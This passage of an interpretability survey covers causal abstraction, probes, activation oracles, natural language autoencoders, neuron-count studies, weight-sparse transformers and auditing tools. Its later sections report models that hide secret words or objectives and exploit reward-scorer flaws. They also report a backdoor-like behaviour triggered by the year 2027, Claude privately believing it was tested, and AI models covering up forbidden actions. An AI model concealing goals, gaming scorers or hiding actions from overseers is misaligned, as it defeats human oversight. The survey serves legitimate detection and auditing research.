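On this view, an explanation of a neural network should name the algorithm it follows, the information it represents, or the training that produced its behaviour, and need not list its parts. For example, the claim that Claude finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying the state as Texas doesn't mention any particular neuron or feature. Marr could likewise describe a cash register's arithmetic without mentioning its gears. Showing that a network follows a given algorithm is difficult, because different algorithms can give the same answers.

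### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

Causal abstraction is a method for testing such claims. A researcher writes down an algorithm, decides which parts of the network correspond to its intermediate values, and checks whether changing those parts has the same effect as changing the matching values in the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, set out the method formally and find a serious problem with it.

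Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and we want to use two inputs to test the hypothesis that it first computes s = x + y and then adds z. On the base input (1, 2, 4), s is 3 and the total is 7. On the source input (5, 4, 1), s is 9 and the total is 10. If we run the hypothesized algorithm on the base input but replace s with its value from the source input, it outputs 9 + 4 = 13. This is the wrong total for both inputs, so the network is unlikely to output it unless we have changed something that plays the role of s.

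The researcher now does the same to the network by activation patching, replacing the activation that is supposed to represent s with the one from the source input. In causal abstraction, researchers call this an interchange intervention. The table shows the results for two networks, each with two neurons whose activations it adds to get the output:

| Neurons | Neuron swapped | Output |
|---|---|---|
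| x + y and z | x + y | 13 |
| x and y + z | x | 11 |
| x and y + z | y + z | 6 |

Both networks add correctly on every input, so it takes the swaps to show that only the first fits the hypothesis. In practice, researchers try many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

The intermediate value can be spread across several neurons. A third network could have two neurons that compute s + 3z and s − z, and output their average. Their activations are 15 and −1 on the base input, and 12 and 8 on the source input. Swapping in only the first neuron's source activation gives an output of 5.5, and swapping in only the second's gives 11.5, so neither neuron represents s alone. But s is a quarter of the first activation plus three quarters of the second, and z is a quarter of the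 difference between them. A researcher can convert the two activations into s and z, change s from 3 to 9, and convert back. The activations become 21 and 5, and the output is 13.

An alignment map is the rule for converting activations into the algorithm's values. Researchers usually train the map until swaps change the network's output as the algorithm predicts, then measure its accuracy on examples not used in training.

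More than one algorithm can pass the same test, as Méloux and colleagues found with XOR. Suppose a network has three neurons that copy x, y and z, and it outputs their sum. If we replace the values of the x and y neurons with those from another input, the output is 5 + 4 + 4 = 13, as the original hypothesis predicts. If we instead replace the values of the y and z neurons, the output is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, as predicted by an algorithm that adds y and z first. The network fits both algorithms, although it adds all three numbers in one step.

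### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter and colleagues prove that if alignment maps can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The proof's main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, and that every possible answer can result from some state of each layer. A complicated enough map can then perform the computation that the researcher credits to the network. Roughly speaking, it identifies the input from the activations, applies the algorithm to it, and chooses a state that leads to the answer the algorithm requires.

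Some networks don't meet the first assumption. In the network with neurons for x and y + z, the inputs (1, 2, 4) and (1, 4, 2) both give activations of 1 and 6. But s is 3 for the first input and 5 for the second, so no map can recover it from the activations. However, Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly keep all the information about their input, if we ignore rounding. They argue that trained networks come close to this.

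They also trained such maps on language models. In one task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate value, which records which name comes first in the second sentence. With a complicated map, models with random weights matched this algorithm on 100% of swaps, although they could not do the task. The largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but with an eight-layer map it matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training.

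The choice of map can also change conclusions about where a network represents something. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of inputs match, meaning that the inputs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, which only take weighted sums of activations, information about whether each pair was equal became much harder to find in the third layer, but with non-linear maps it was easy to find in every layer.

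One response is to allow only linear maps, like the one for the third adding network. The proof doesn't apply to these. In the 410-million-parameter model, they became nearly perfect only towards the end of training, roughly as the model's performance improved. But this restriction assumes that networks represent information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may have learned some of the task too.

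Another response is that the proof shows only that a suitable map exists, not that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues compare the map in their proof to extreme overfitting. Their trained maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but when they tested one on names that had not appeared in its training, its accuracy was low. A map that had found how the model represents the order of names should work for any names. Researchers therefore need test examples that differ substantially from the training examples.

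Researchers could also count the map as part of the explanation. Under ARC's surprise accounting, for example, an eight-layer map would add many bits to the total, so a short algorithm that needed one would no longer look like a short explanation. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and advise deciding case by case.

### What a successful probe does not show

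Researchers had a similar argument about probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. For example, a researcher could train one to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using a model's activations for 800 reviews, then test it on another 200. If it gets 190 right, the activations contain information about the reviewer's opinion, and a weighted sum can extract most of it.

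But the model might not use that information. In the network that copies x, y and z, a weighted sum with weights 1, −1 and 0 gives x − y exactly. Changing the input from (1, 2, 4) to (2, 1, 4) changes this difference from −1 to 1, but the output is 7 both times. Researchers adopted causal abstraction partly to address this weakness, because interchange interventions test whether changing the information changes the output.

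A probe can also succeed by detecting something other than the property the researcher has in mind. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, in which a player gives clues to a secret word without saying it. Each copy had one secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon". Linear probes could identify the word from the activations almost perfectly, even when the copy was answering an unrelated request. But the probes were trained and tested on examples from the same copies, so, as Bersia and Gaintseva point out, they may have recognised some other trace of a copy's training that was unrelated to the word's meaning.

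More complicated probes can extract more information, but they can also memorise the answers. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers proposed several remedies, such as controlling for how much a probe can memorise, but never settled how complicated a probe should be.

### Models trained to read activations

A probe can be used to answer only one question, so each new question requires another probe. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed LatentQA, in which a language model receives another model's activations and answers questions about them in words. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models on a wider range of tasks, hoping the models could answer almost any question.

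Their oracle is a further-trained copy of the model whose activations it reads. Suppose a researcher runs the original model on a film review and saves three vectors from the residual stream. They then give the oracle three placeholder tokens followed by the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle doesn't receive the review. Instead, after its second layer, the researcher adds one saved vector v to the oracle's own vector h at each placeholder:

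h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it. If h has length 10 and v has length 50, v shrinks to a fifth of its length. This lets the oracle handle vectors from different layers, which may have very different lengths.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about an assistant's instructions, such as an order to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it received. These prediction examples need no human labels, so researchers can make as many as they like from ordinary text. Training an oracle for an eight-billion-parameter model took only the equivalent of ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

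The researchers then asked the oracles about things that were not in any text the original model had read. In one test, oracles had to name the secret words of 20 Taboo models. They were right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the models. The oracles had never been trained on activations from models with secrets.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that an oracle gives an answer without showing the mechanism behind it. We may learn from a correct answer that a model represents a secret word, but not how the model uses that word to choose clues. The oracle is also a large neural network, so researchers who use it to explain another network are relying on a second one that nobody fully understands.

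### Answers that do not come from the activations

An oracle can answer correctly without revealing anything new about the model it reads. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined a common test with questions such as which currency a country uses. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with LatentQA received another copy's activations for a text about the country and scored 0.64 on average across six kinds of question. An ordinary copy scored the same when it received only the text. Much of the text could be reconstructed from the activations, so the trained model could have recovered "United States" from them and supplied "dollar" from its own knowledge.

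To separate what the two models had learned, Li and colleagues made up people with invented attributes, such as foods that don't exist. When only the model being read had learned these facts, the trained reader got every question wrong. They then trained only the reader on a similar set of facts. It answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, although the model it was reading had never learned any of these facts. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some correct answers were probably lucky guesses. But even those guesses would mislead a researcher trying to find out what the other model had learned.

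Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles in a similar way, using fictional people who were randomly assigned real foods, sports and other attributes. The original model had learned the biographies, but the oracle had not, and the only text was the person's name. Oracles for three open models named the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies. This suggests that they got some information from the activations, though most of their answers were wrong. They also did not indicate when they were guessing, because they had not been trained to express uncertainty.

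In 2026, several groups tried to make oracles more reliable. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026) thought that many of the LatentQA training questions encouraged guessing because their answers couldn't easily be found in the activations. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and ask a question about the second part. The answer had to be hard to work out from the text of the first part but plausibly present in its activations. With this and other changes, the score on their tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where guessing scores 0.

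Bauer and colleagues also filtered out guesses by asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight replies agreed. On a Taboo test, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter. Filtering doesn't help with answers that are too vague to be wrong, which make up about half of oracles' free-text answers, according to a finding cited in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026). Oracles are still being developed, and a recipe in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), from November, gives the oracle activations from every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model.

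An oracle can also fail to report something that it has access to. Bersia and Gaintseva trained oracles on activations from their Taboo copies, expecting each oracle to become an expert on the copy it was trained on. They tested them on copies that were willing to give clues and whose training had consisted only of Taboo:

| Oracle trained on | Named the secret word |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
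| A copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% |

Training the oracle on a word's activations made it worse at naming that word. Probes could still find the word inside the oracle, so the information was present but missing from the answer. A researcher who asks an oracle whether a model is hiding something therefore can't treat "no" as strong evidence that it isn't.

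### Descriptions that can be turned back into activations

With real models, researchers usually don't know the right answer to a question about an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this problem by training two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. An explanation counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*). The method resembles a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph of text in place of the list of features.

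When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers supported this finding with other methods, which was necessary because an accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. If the first copy always wrote "the author is a pirate" for French text, the second copy could learn to produce the activation for French from that phrase. The reconstruction would be excellent, but the description would mislead anyone who read it.

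*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that something like this can happen. Before the two copies train together, they learn from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. The researchers replaced these guesses with implausible statements for the model Qwen2.5-7B. After training, the autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as normal autoencoders did, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Accurate reconstruction therefore shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not that its words have their usual meaning.

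### Explaining a network by its training

A network's training can explain why it has a behaviour, even if nobody knows which parts produce it. Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying networks at this level. For example, the neuron in Bricken and colleagues' hypothetical one-neuron model responds to more than one feature because doing so lowers the loss. A description of when the neuron fires would not include this reason.

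In 2025, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering. According to Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit or particular weights as responsible. Potts defends interpretability, but considers this a case in which it could have proved useful and apparently played no part.

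AI Beat (2026) reports a more recent case, in which Claude sometimes replied in an unexpected language. A natural language autoencoder's descriptions of Claude's activations suggested that the model was inferring the user's language from subtle cues. Anthropic's researchers followed this lead and traced the behaviour to malformed training data, which explained why the model had learned to respond that way. Neither the descriptions nor the explanation required a list of the neurons involved.

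Researchers can test an explanation of this kind by changing the supposed cause and training the model again. If removing the malformed data stops the odd replies, and removing a similar amount of other data does not, they have good reason to think the malformed data caused the replies. Retraining a large model is expensive. The method also explains a tendency better than a single reply, since a model may have learned from thousands of examples to respond to a cue, and the data may not show which cue it picked up in a particular conversation.

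### Where two large teams now put their effort

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from explaining whole networks by their parts. Neel Nanda and others at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that their team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now work on problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well and where their skills give them an advantage. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda's first example of influential work is Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

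A year later, Anthropic's team described a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying how models think "at different levels of abstraction".

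Lindsey gives practical reasons for this. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people may miss problems if they only read the text. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Claude and other AI models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time and what led to its decisions.

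These reasons concern which research is most urgent, and they don't imply that neurons or features are the wrong units. Goodfire was publishing its case for neurons during the same months. But Anthropic's investigators mostly ask what a model represented and what in its training or situation caused its behaviour, and they can often make progress on those questions without first explaining every part.

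## How many neurons an explanation needs

How well a list of neurons explains a network, rather than only restating it, depends partly on how long the list has to be. If 200 neurons account for a behaviour, a person could read a description of each one in an hour, but even perfect descriptions of 200,000 neurons would be of little use without a shorter account of how they fit together. To measure how many neurons are needed, some researchers look for the smallest circuit that produces one behaviour, and others remove neurons while a model reads ordinary text. The results can differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

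### About 200 neurons for verb agreement

In earlier comparisons, circuits made of neurons had to be much larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues closed this gap for Llama-3.1-8B by changing how they searched for circuits.

The first change was to count the activations inside an MLP layer as its neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the numbers in the layer's output, which the layer computes by multiplying each neuron's activation by that neuron's output vector and adding up the results. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of the 4,096 output numbers mixes contributions from all 14,336 neurons in the layer. No nonlinearity acts on these numbers separately, so there is little reason to expect any one of them to have a role of its own. Using activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

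The second change was a better estimate of each neuron's contribution. The researchers first used integrated gradients, which moves an activation from a baseline to its real value in small steps and averages the gradient along the way. This fixes the error in the earlier example, where the score was ReLU(a − 2) and a was 3. Between 0 and 3, the gradient is 0 for two thirds of the way and 1 for the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying by 3 gives 1, the amount the score falls when the neuron is off. But the method took ten backward calculations and is known to be noisy in deep networks.

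A method called RelP, which takes one backward pass, gave better results. RelP treats parts of the model as fixed multipliers for the prompt being studied, including the attention pattern and part of the SiLU function. SiLU(z) is z times 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and RelP holds the second factor constant. If z is 2, that factor is 0.88, and 2 × 0.88 gives 1.76, the value of SiLU(2). The ordinary gradient is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 would give 2.18.

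A gated neuron also multiplies two numbers. In the invented "bank" neuron, the gate gave 1.76 and the up vector gave −3, so the activation was −5.3. If either number were zero, the activation would be zero, so an estimate that credited each with the full −5.3 would count the activation twice. RelP avoids this by crediting each with half.

The researchers tested the circuits on sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next word should be "does", not "do". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the neurons and 40 other pairs to test them. Circuits of about 200 neurons, less than 0.05% of the model's 458,752, had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. They did about as well as circuits with the same number of autoencoder features. Unlike the autoencoder features, the neurons need no error terms.

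The figure of 200 leaves out the connections between neurons, as well as attention, which has to carry information about the subject to the position of the verb. Starting with the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. If the explanation lies in the connections, their number is the more relevant figure, and 100,000 is far too many to read through.

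### Twenty-three neurons for the capital of Texas

Arora and colleagues also traced circuits for 50 questions similar to Anthropic's, which asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely answers. They read Choi and colleagues' descriptions of these neurons and picked out 23 neurons that seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, for capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, outputting a capital and outputting "Austin". Anthropic had used transcoder features to find the same kinds of groups in a different model.

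The researchers tested each group separately by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for states. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

The test was repeated on all 50 questions for one neuron in the "say a capital" group, which Choi and colleagues' database describes as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing this neuron alone, to between zero and twice its normal activation, could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of the questions.

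This effect is much larger than any that Huang and colleagues got from a single neuron in GPT-2 XL. It also seems to conflict with Shone and Dunlap, who found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But a model that answers "Texas" may still store the fact that Austin is the capital. It seems to have identified the state and then failed to name its capital. One neuron may control what kind of answer the model gives even if the fact is stored across many.

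The 23 neurons are the ones that a person found meaningful, so they don't show how many the model needs. The other 234 also contributed to the answer, but the researchers left them out of their explanation. They say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, so they built ADAG, which groups the neurons automatically.

### Removing weak activations from ordinary text

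A circuit for one question is weak evidence of how many neurons a model uses for everything else. Tigges and colleagues measured this number on general text, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model contains many small MLPs, called experts. A router chooses a few of them for each token, and an additional shared expert processes every token.

In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. When the researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

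If the normal loss were 2, it would rise by 0.058. On average, a token that the model had given a probability of 50% would then get about 47%. But the average would be the same if all the harm fell on one token in 100. The loss on those tokens would then rise by 5.8, and the model would give the right token about 1/330 of its previous probability. The researchers' choice of texts therefore matters. testingthewaters asked Goodfire about this and suggested testing random words, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and malicious prompts.

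The result shortens the account of what the model does at one token. The strongest 320 neurons are different for every token, so the result doesn't mean that Goodfire could delete the other 92.2% for good. A neuron for Colorado might be among the strongest in a text about Denver and be set to zero almost everywhere else, but a complete account of the model would still have to include it.

### Larger models need more neurons per token

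Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model. In late November 2026, inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. The group capped the rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

The share of neurons fell as the models got larger. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token, and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number it needed was about 20 times higher. The number rose in all four dense families:

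| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Which trend matters depends on the question. The falling share supports Goodfire's point that large models are sparser. The number of neurons matters more to someone who wants to read an explanation. At five seconds per description, reading about the 286,000 neurons needed for one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would take around 400 hours.

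These counts may be higher than necessary. The method keeps the neurons with the strongest activations, but a weaker neuron may have more effect on the next token than a strong one. Choosing neurons by their estimated effect, as Arora and colleagues did, might give smaller numbers. The comparison across sizes may also slightly overstate how many neurons large models need relative to small ones. Large models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount, and their predictions have to stay closer to the original ones.

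inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out the shared expert, which the researchers never touched. The figures imply that it has about 500 neurons in each layer. Adding these to both sides turns 320 out of 4,096 into roughly 820 out of 4,600, or about 18%. This is a harsh way to count, since some of the shared expert's neurons could probably be removed too. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss. That is about one and a half times Goodfire's figure, but still lower than the share for any Gemma 3 model.

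The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert only tokens from computer code, a neuron there that responds to any bracket will seem to respond only to brackets in code. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with an ordinary clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. The group has not tested this on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

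This was the new group's first post on the forum LessWrong. The group asked Goodfire in particular to point out mistakes, but the post had no comments in its first days. inneratom-ai is also planning a study to test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

### Why one behaviour takes so few

A circuit of 200 neurons for verb agreement and a count of 286,000 for ordinary text come from different models, but both could be true of the same model. The verb test measures only how much higher the model scores "does" than "do". Thousands of other neurons may help detect that a verb should come next, that the sentence is in the present tense and that the English is formal. If they raise the scores of "does" and "do" equally, they don't change the test result. They do affect the loss on ordinary text, which depends on the probabilities of all possible tokens.

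The ablations also differ. Arora and colleagues replaced the missing activations with averages over sentences of the same kind, which preserves whatever the sentences have in common. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 4 on every test sentence because a verb comes next in each, its average is also 4, and ablating it changes nothing. Tigges and colleagues set the missing activations to zero, which removes this shared information too.

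A prediction can depend on many neurons even if each part of it uses few. Suppose predicting a token requires a model to compute 500 things, such as the token's grammar, topic, tone and spelling, and each takes 200 neurons. The prediction could need up to 100,000 neurons, depending on how much the groups overlap, but a researcher who studied any one of the 500 would find a circuit of only 200.

The length of an explanation can differ from the number of neurons it covers. One formula covered nearly all 512 neurons in the addition network, which makes for a short explanation by the standard of compact proofs. But the 200 neurons for verb agreement could turn out to have little in common, and then their explanation would need 200 entries.

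### Networks trained to have few connections

Researchers can also train models to have small circuits, rather than look for small circuits in existing models. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models in which most weights are exactly zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

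With so few connections, a neuron can take input from only a few of the numbers in the residual stream. This limits how widely the model can spread a concept across those numbers, and it leaves researchers fewer connections to follow.

The models learned from Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue. For each task, they trained a program to remove as many parts of the model as possible while keeping performance at a fixed level. They held each removed part at its average over the general training data, which is a stricter test than using its average over the task. The remaining parts formed circuits about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Deleting only the circuit also badly damaged performance on the task.

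One of the tasks is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another activates positively for a double mark and negatively for a single mark. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the mark the model writes. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so even in a circuit this small, most of their connections lead outside it.

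A second circuit detects whether a Python list is inside another list, so that the model can close it with one bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would leave out the second closing bracket on long nested lists. The model made this mistake even with no parts removed, so the circuit seems to capture something the full model does.

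Some of the circuits may not reflect how the models actually compute their answers. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) reproduces the main results but presents evidence of this mismatch. A program that searches for the smallest set of parts able to do a task may find a set that does it differently from the whole model. Méloux and colleagues' 85 XOR circuits raise the same concern.

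### What sparse weights cost

In a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They call these models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. In the forum post *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they say the main aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this size limit and the extra computing as problems.

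Researchers have also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They train the two to work together, with small networks called bridges that translate the activations of one into those of the other at each layer. The results are preliminary. As with a transcoder, there is a risk that the sparse model reaches the same outputs as the dense one by different steps.

A small circuit may still contain parts that are hard to describe. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how well single weights in the MLP layers can be described. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function to identify those places. Huang and colleagues had suggested using code this way to describe neurons.

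A function passes only if the weight matters where the function says it does and hardly matters elsewhere. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring it only at the places that the function picks out reduces the rise to 0.002, which recovers 80% of the damage. Restoring it only at all the other places reduces the rise to 0.009, which recovers 10%. The score is the lower of 80% and 100% − 10%, so it is 80%, and the pass mark is 75%. The function may not pick out more than half of all tokens. To count as robust, it also had to do well on ten sets of text that the language model had not seen:

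| Model | Non-zero weights with a robust description |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories have the same architecture, so the difference between them is good evidence that sparse training makes single weights easier to describe. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models had robust descriptions. But at least 85% of the non-zero weights in each sparse model had none, even though these models are tiny and were trained to be readable. Some of those weights may have several functions that a single short description can't cover, and many have so little effect on the loss that the test can't measure it reliably.

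## What each kind of explanation lets people predict, detect and change

Descriptions of a network's parts should let people do things they couldn't do with the weights alone, such as catch a harmful request or discover that a model is withholding information. The descriptions should also be compared with simpler methods that don't require them, such as questioning the model, searching text for keywords or training a classifier on labelled examples. In recent comparisons, the simpler methods have often worked better.

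### Detecting harmful text

In the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own neurons can detect harmful text without further training. For example, if a neuron's description mentions instructions for making explosives, a monitor could raise an alarm whenever that neuron's activation is high. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons from open models, using the passages that activate each neuron most, its automated description and its J-lens readout.

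These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So neuron descriptions are most useful for a new kind of harm, before anyone has collected enough examples to train a classifier.

Features from sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 features could, but on unfamiliar requests it did clearly worse than the probe on raw activations. The team then gave research on autoencoders a lower priority.

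Anthropic had reached a milder conclusion in 2024 with classifiers for text about biological weapons. Features worked better than raw activations in a few situations, but they added a lot of complexity, and raw activations were a strong baseline. This makes sense because detecting something already known doesn't require a list of everything else the model represents, and a probe on raw activations can use everything in them, including whatever the autoencoder fails to copy.

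### Steering a model

Researchers steer a model by adding a vector to its residual stream while it generates text. A neuron also adds a vector to the stream when it fires, so Shone and Dunlap added the output vectors of chosen neurons directly. This changed the models' behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did.

That is a good result for vectors that need no training, but trained methods are not the strongest alternative. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared ways of making two Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their answers. Another model rated each answer on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that made the model write only about the Golden Gate Bridge, whatever the question, would therefore score zero.

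Asking for the concept in the prompt beat every other method, and fine-tuning came second. Autoencoder features were not competitive, either on this task or at detecting concepts. One of the best detection methods subtracted the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and used the difference as a direction.

Prompting doesn't suit every purpose. For example, telling a model that a situation is real isn't a reliable way to learn how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Anthropic used steering to study this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Nanda points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better in that case than more complex methods.

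Steering can also have effects not covered by a part's description. Anthropic found that features apparently related to gender bias could also change a model's age bias considerably. In the same experiments, a "neutrality" feature reduced nine kinds of social bias without much apparent harm to the model's abilities. Researchers could not have relied on the labels to predict either result, and had to test the features.

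### Finding hidden behaviours

Detection and steering start with a known target, but an auditor has to find out what is wrong with a model. Auditing is closer to the situation many people hope interpretability will help with.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers, then asked four teams to identify its objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Autoencoders helped, but the successful teams could also search the training data, so it's unclear how much the autoencoders contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with natural language autoencoders did better than the baselines, and could succeed even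 without the training data.

A larger comparison, *AuditBench* (2026), contains 56 models with hidden behaviours that they do not reveal when asked. An AI investigator did best when it questioned them with tools that used other models to generate many different prompts. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but some tools that worked well on their own did not improve the investigator's results.

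Shone and Dunlap obtained a better result for neurons. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on their work, they collected 68 LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weight changes that alter a model's behaviour. Of these, 58 had a hidden behaviour, such as believing false facts or assuming the user's gender, and 10 were clean. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each model without being told what it had been trained to do. It investigated the 58 models with hidden behaviours three times with each of three sets of tools:

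| Tools | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs only | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Outputs and steering, plus neuron readings | 75% |

One model had learned to bring up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the auditor's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it all three times.

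Each set of tools was used in 174 audits, so adding neuron readings to steering led to about 24 more correct answers than steering alone. Steering had already added about 37. The neuron readings might have added more if they had come before steering, since both tools probably reveal some of the same behaviours. The percentages leave out the 10 clean models, so they don't measure how often the auditor raised a false alarm. Claude Opus 5.5 both wrote and graded the answers, although it graded them against a description of each model's training.

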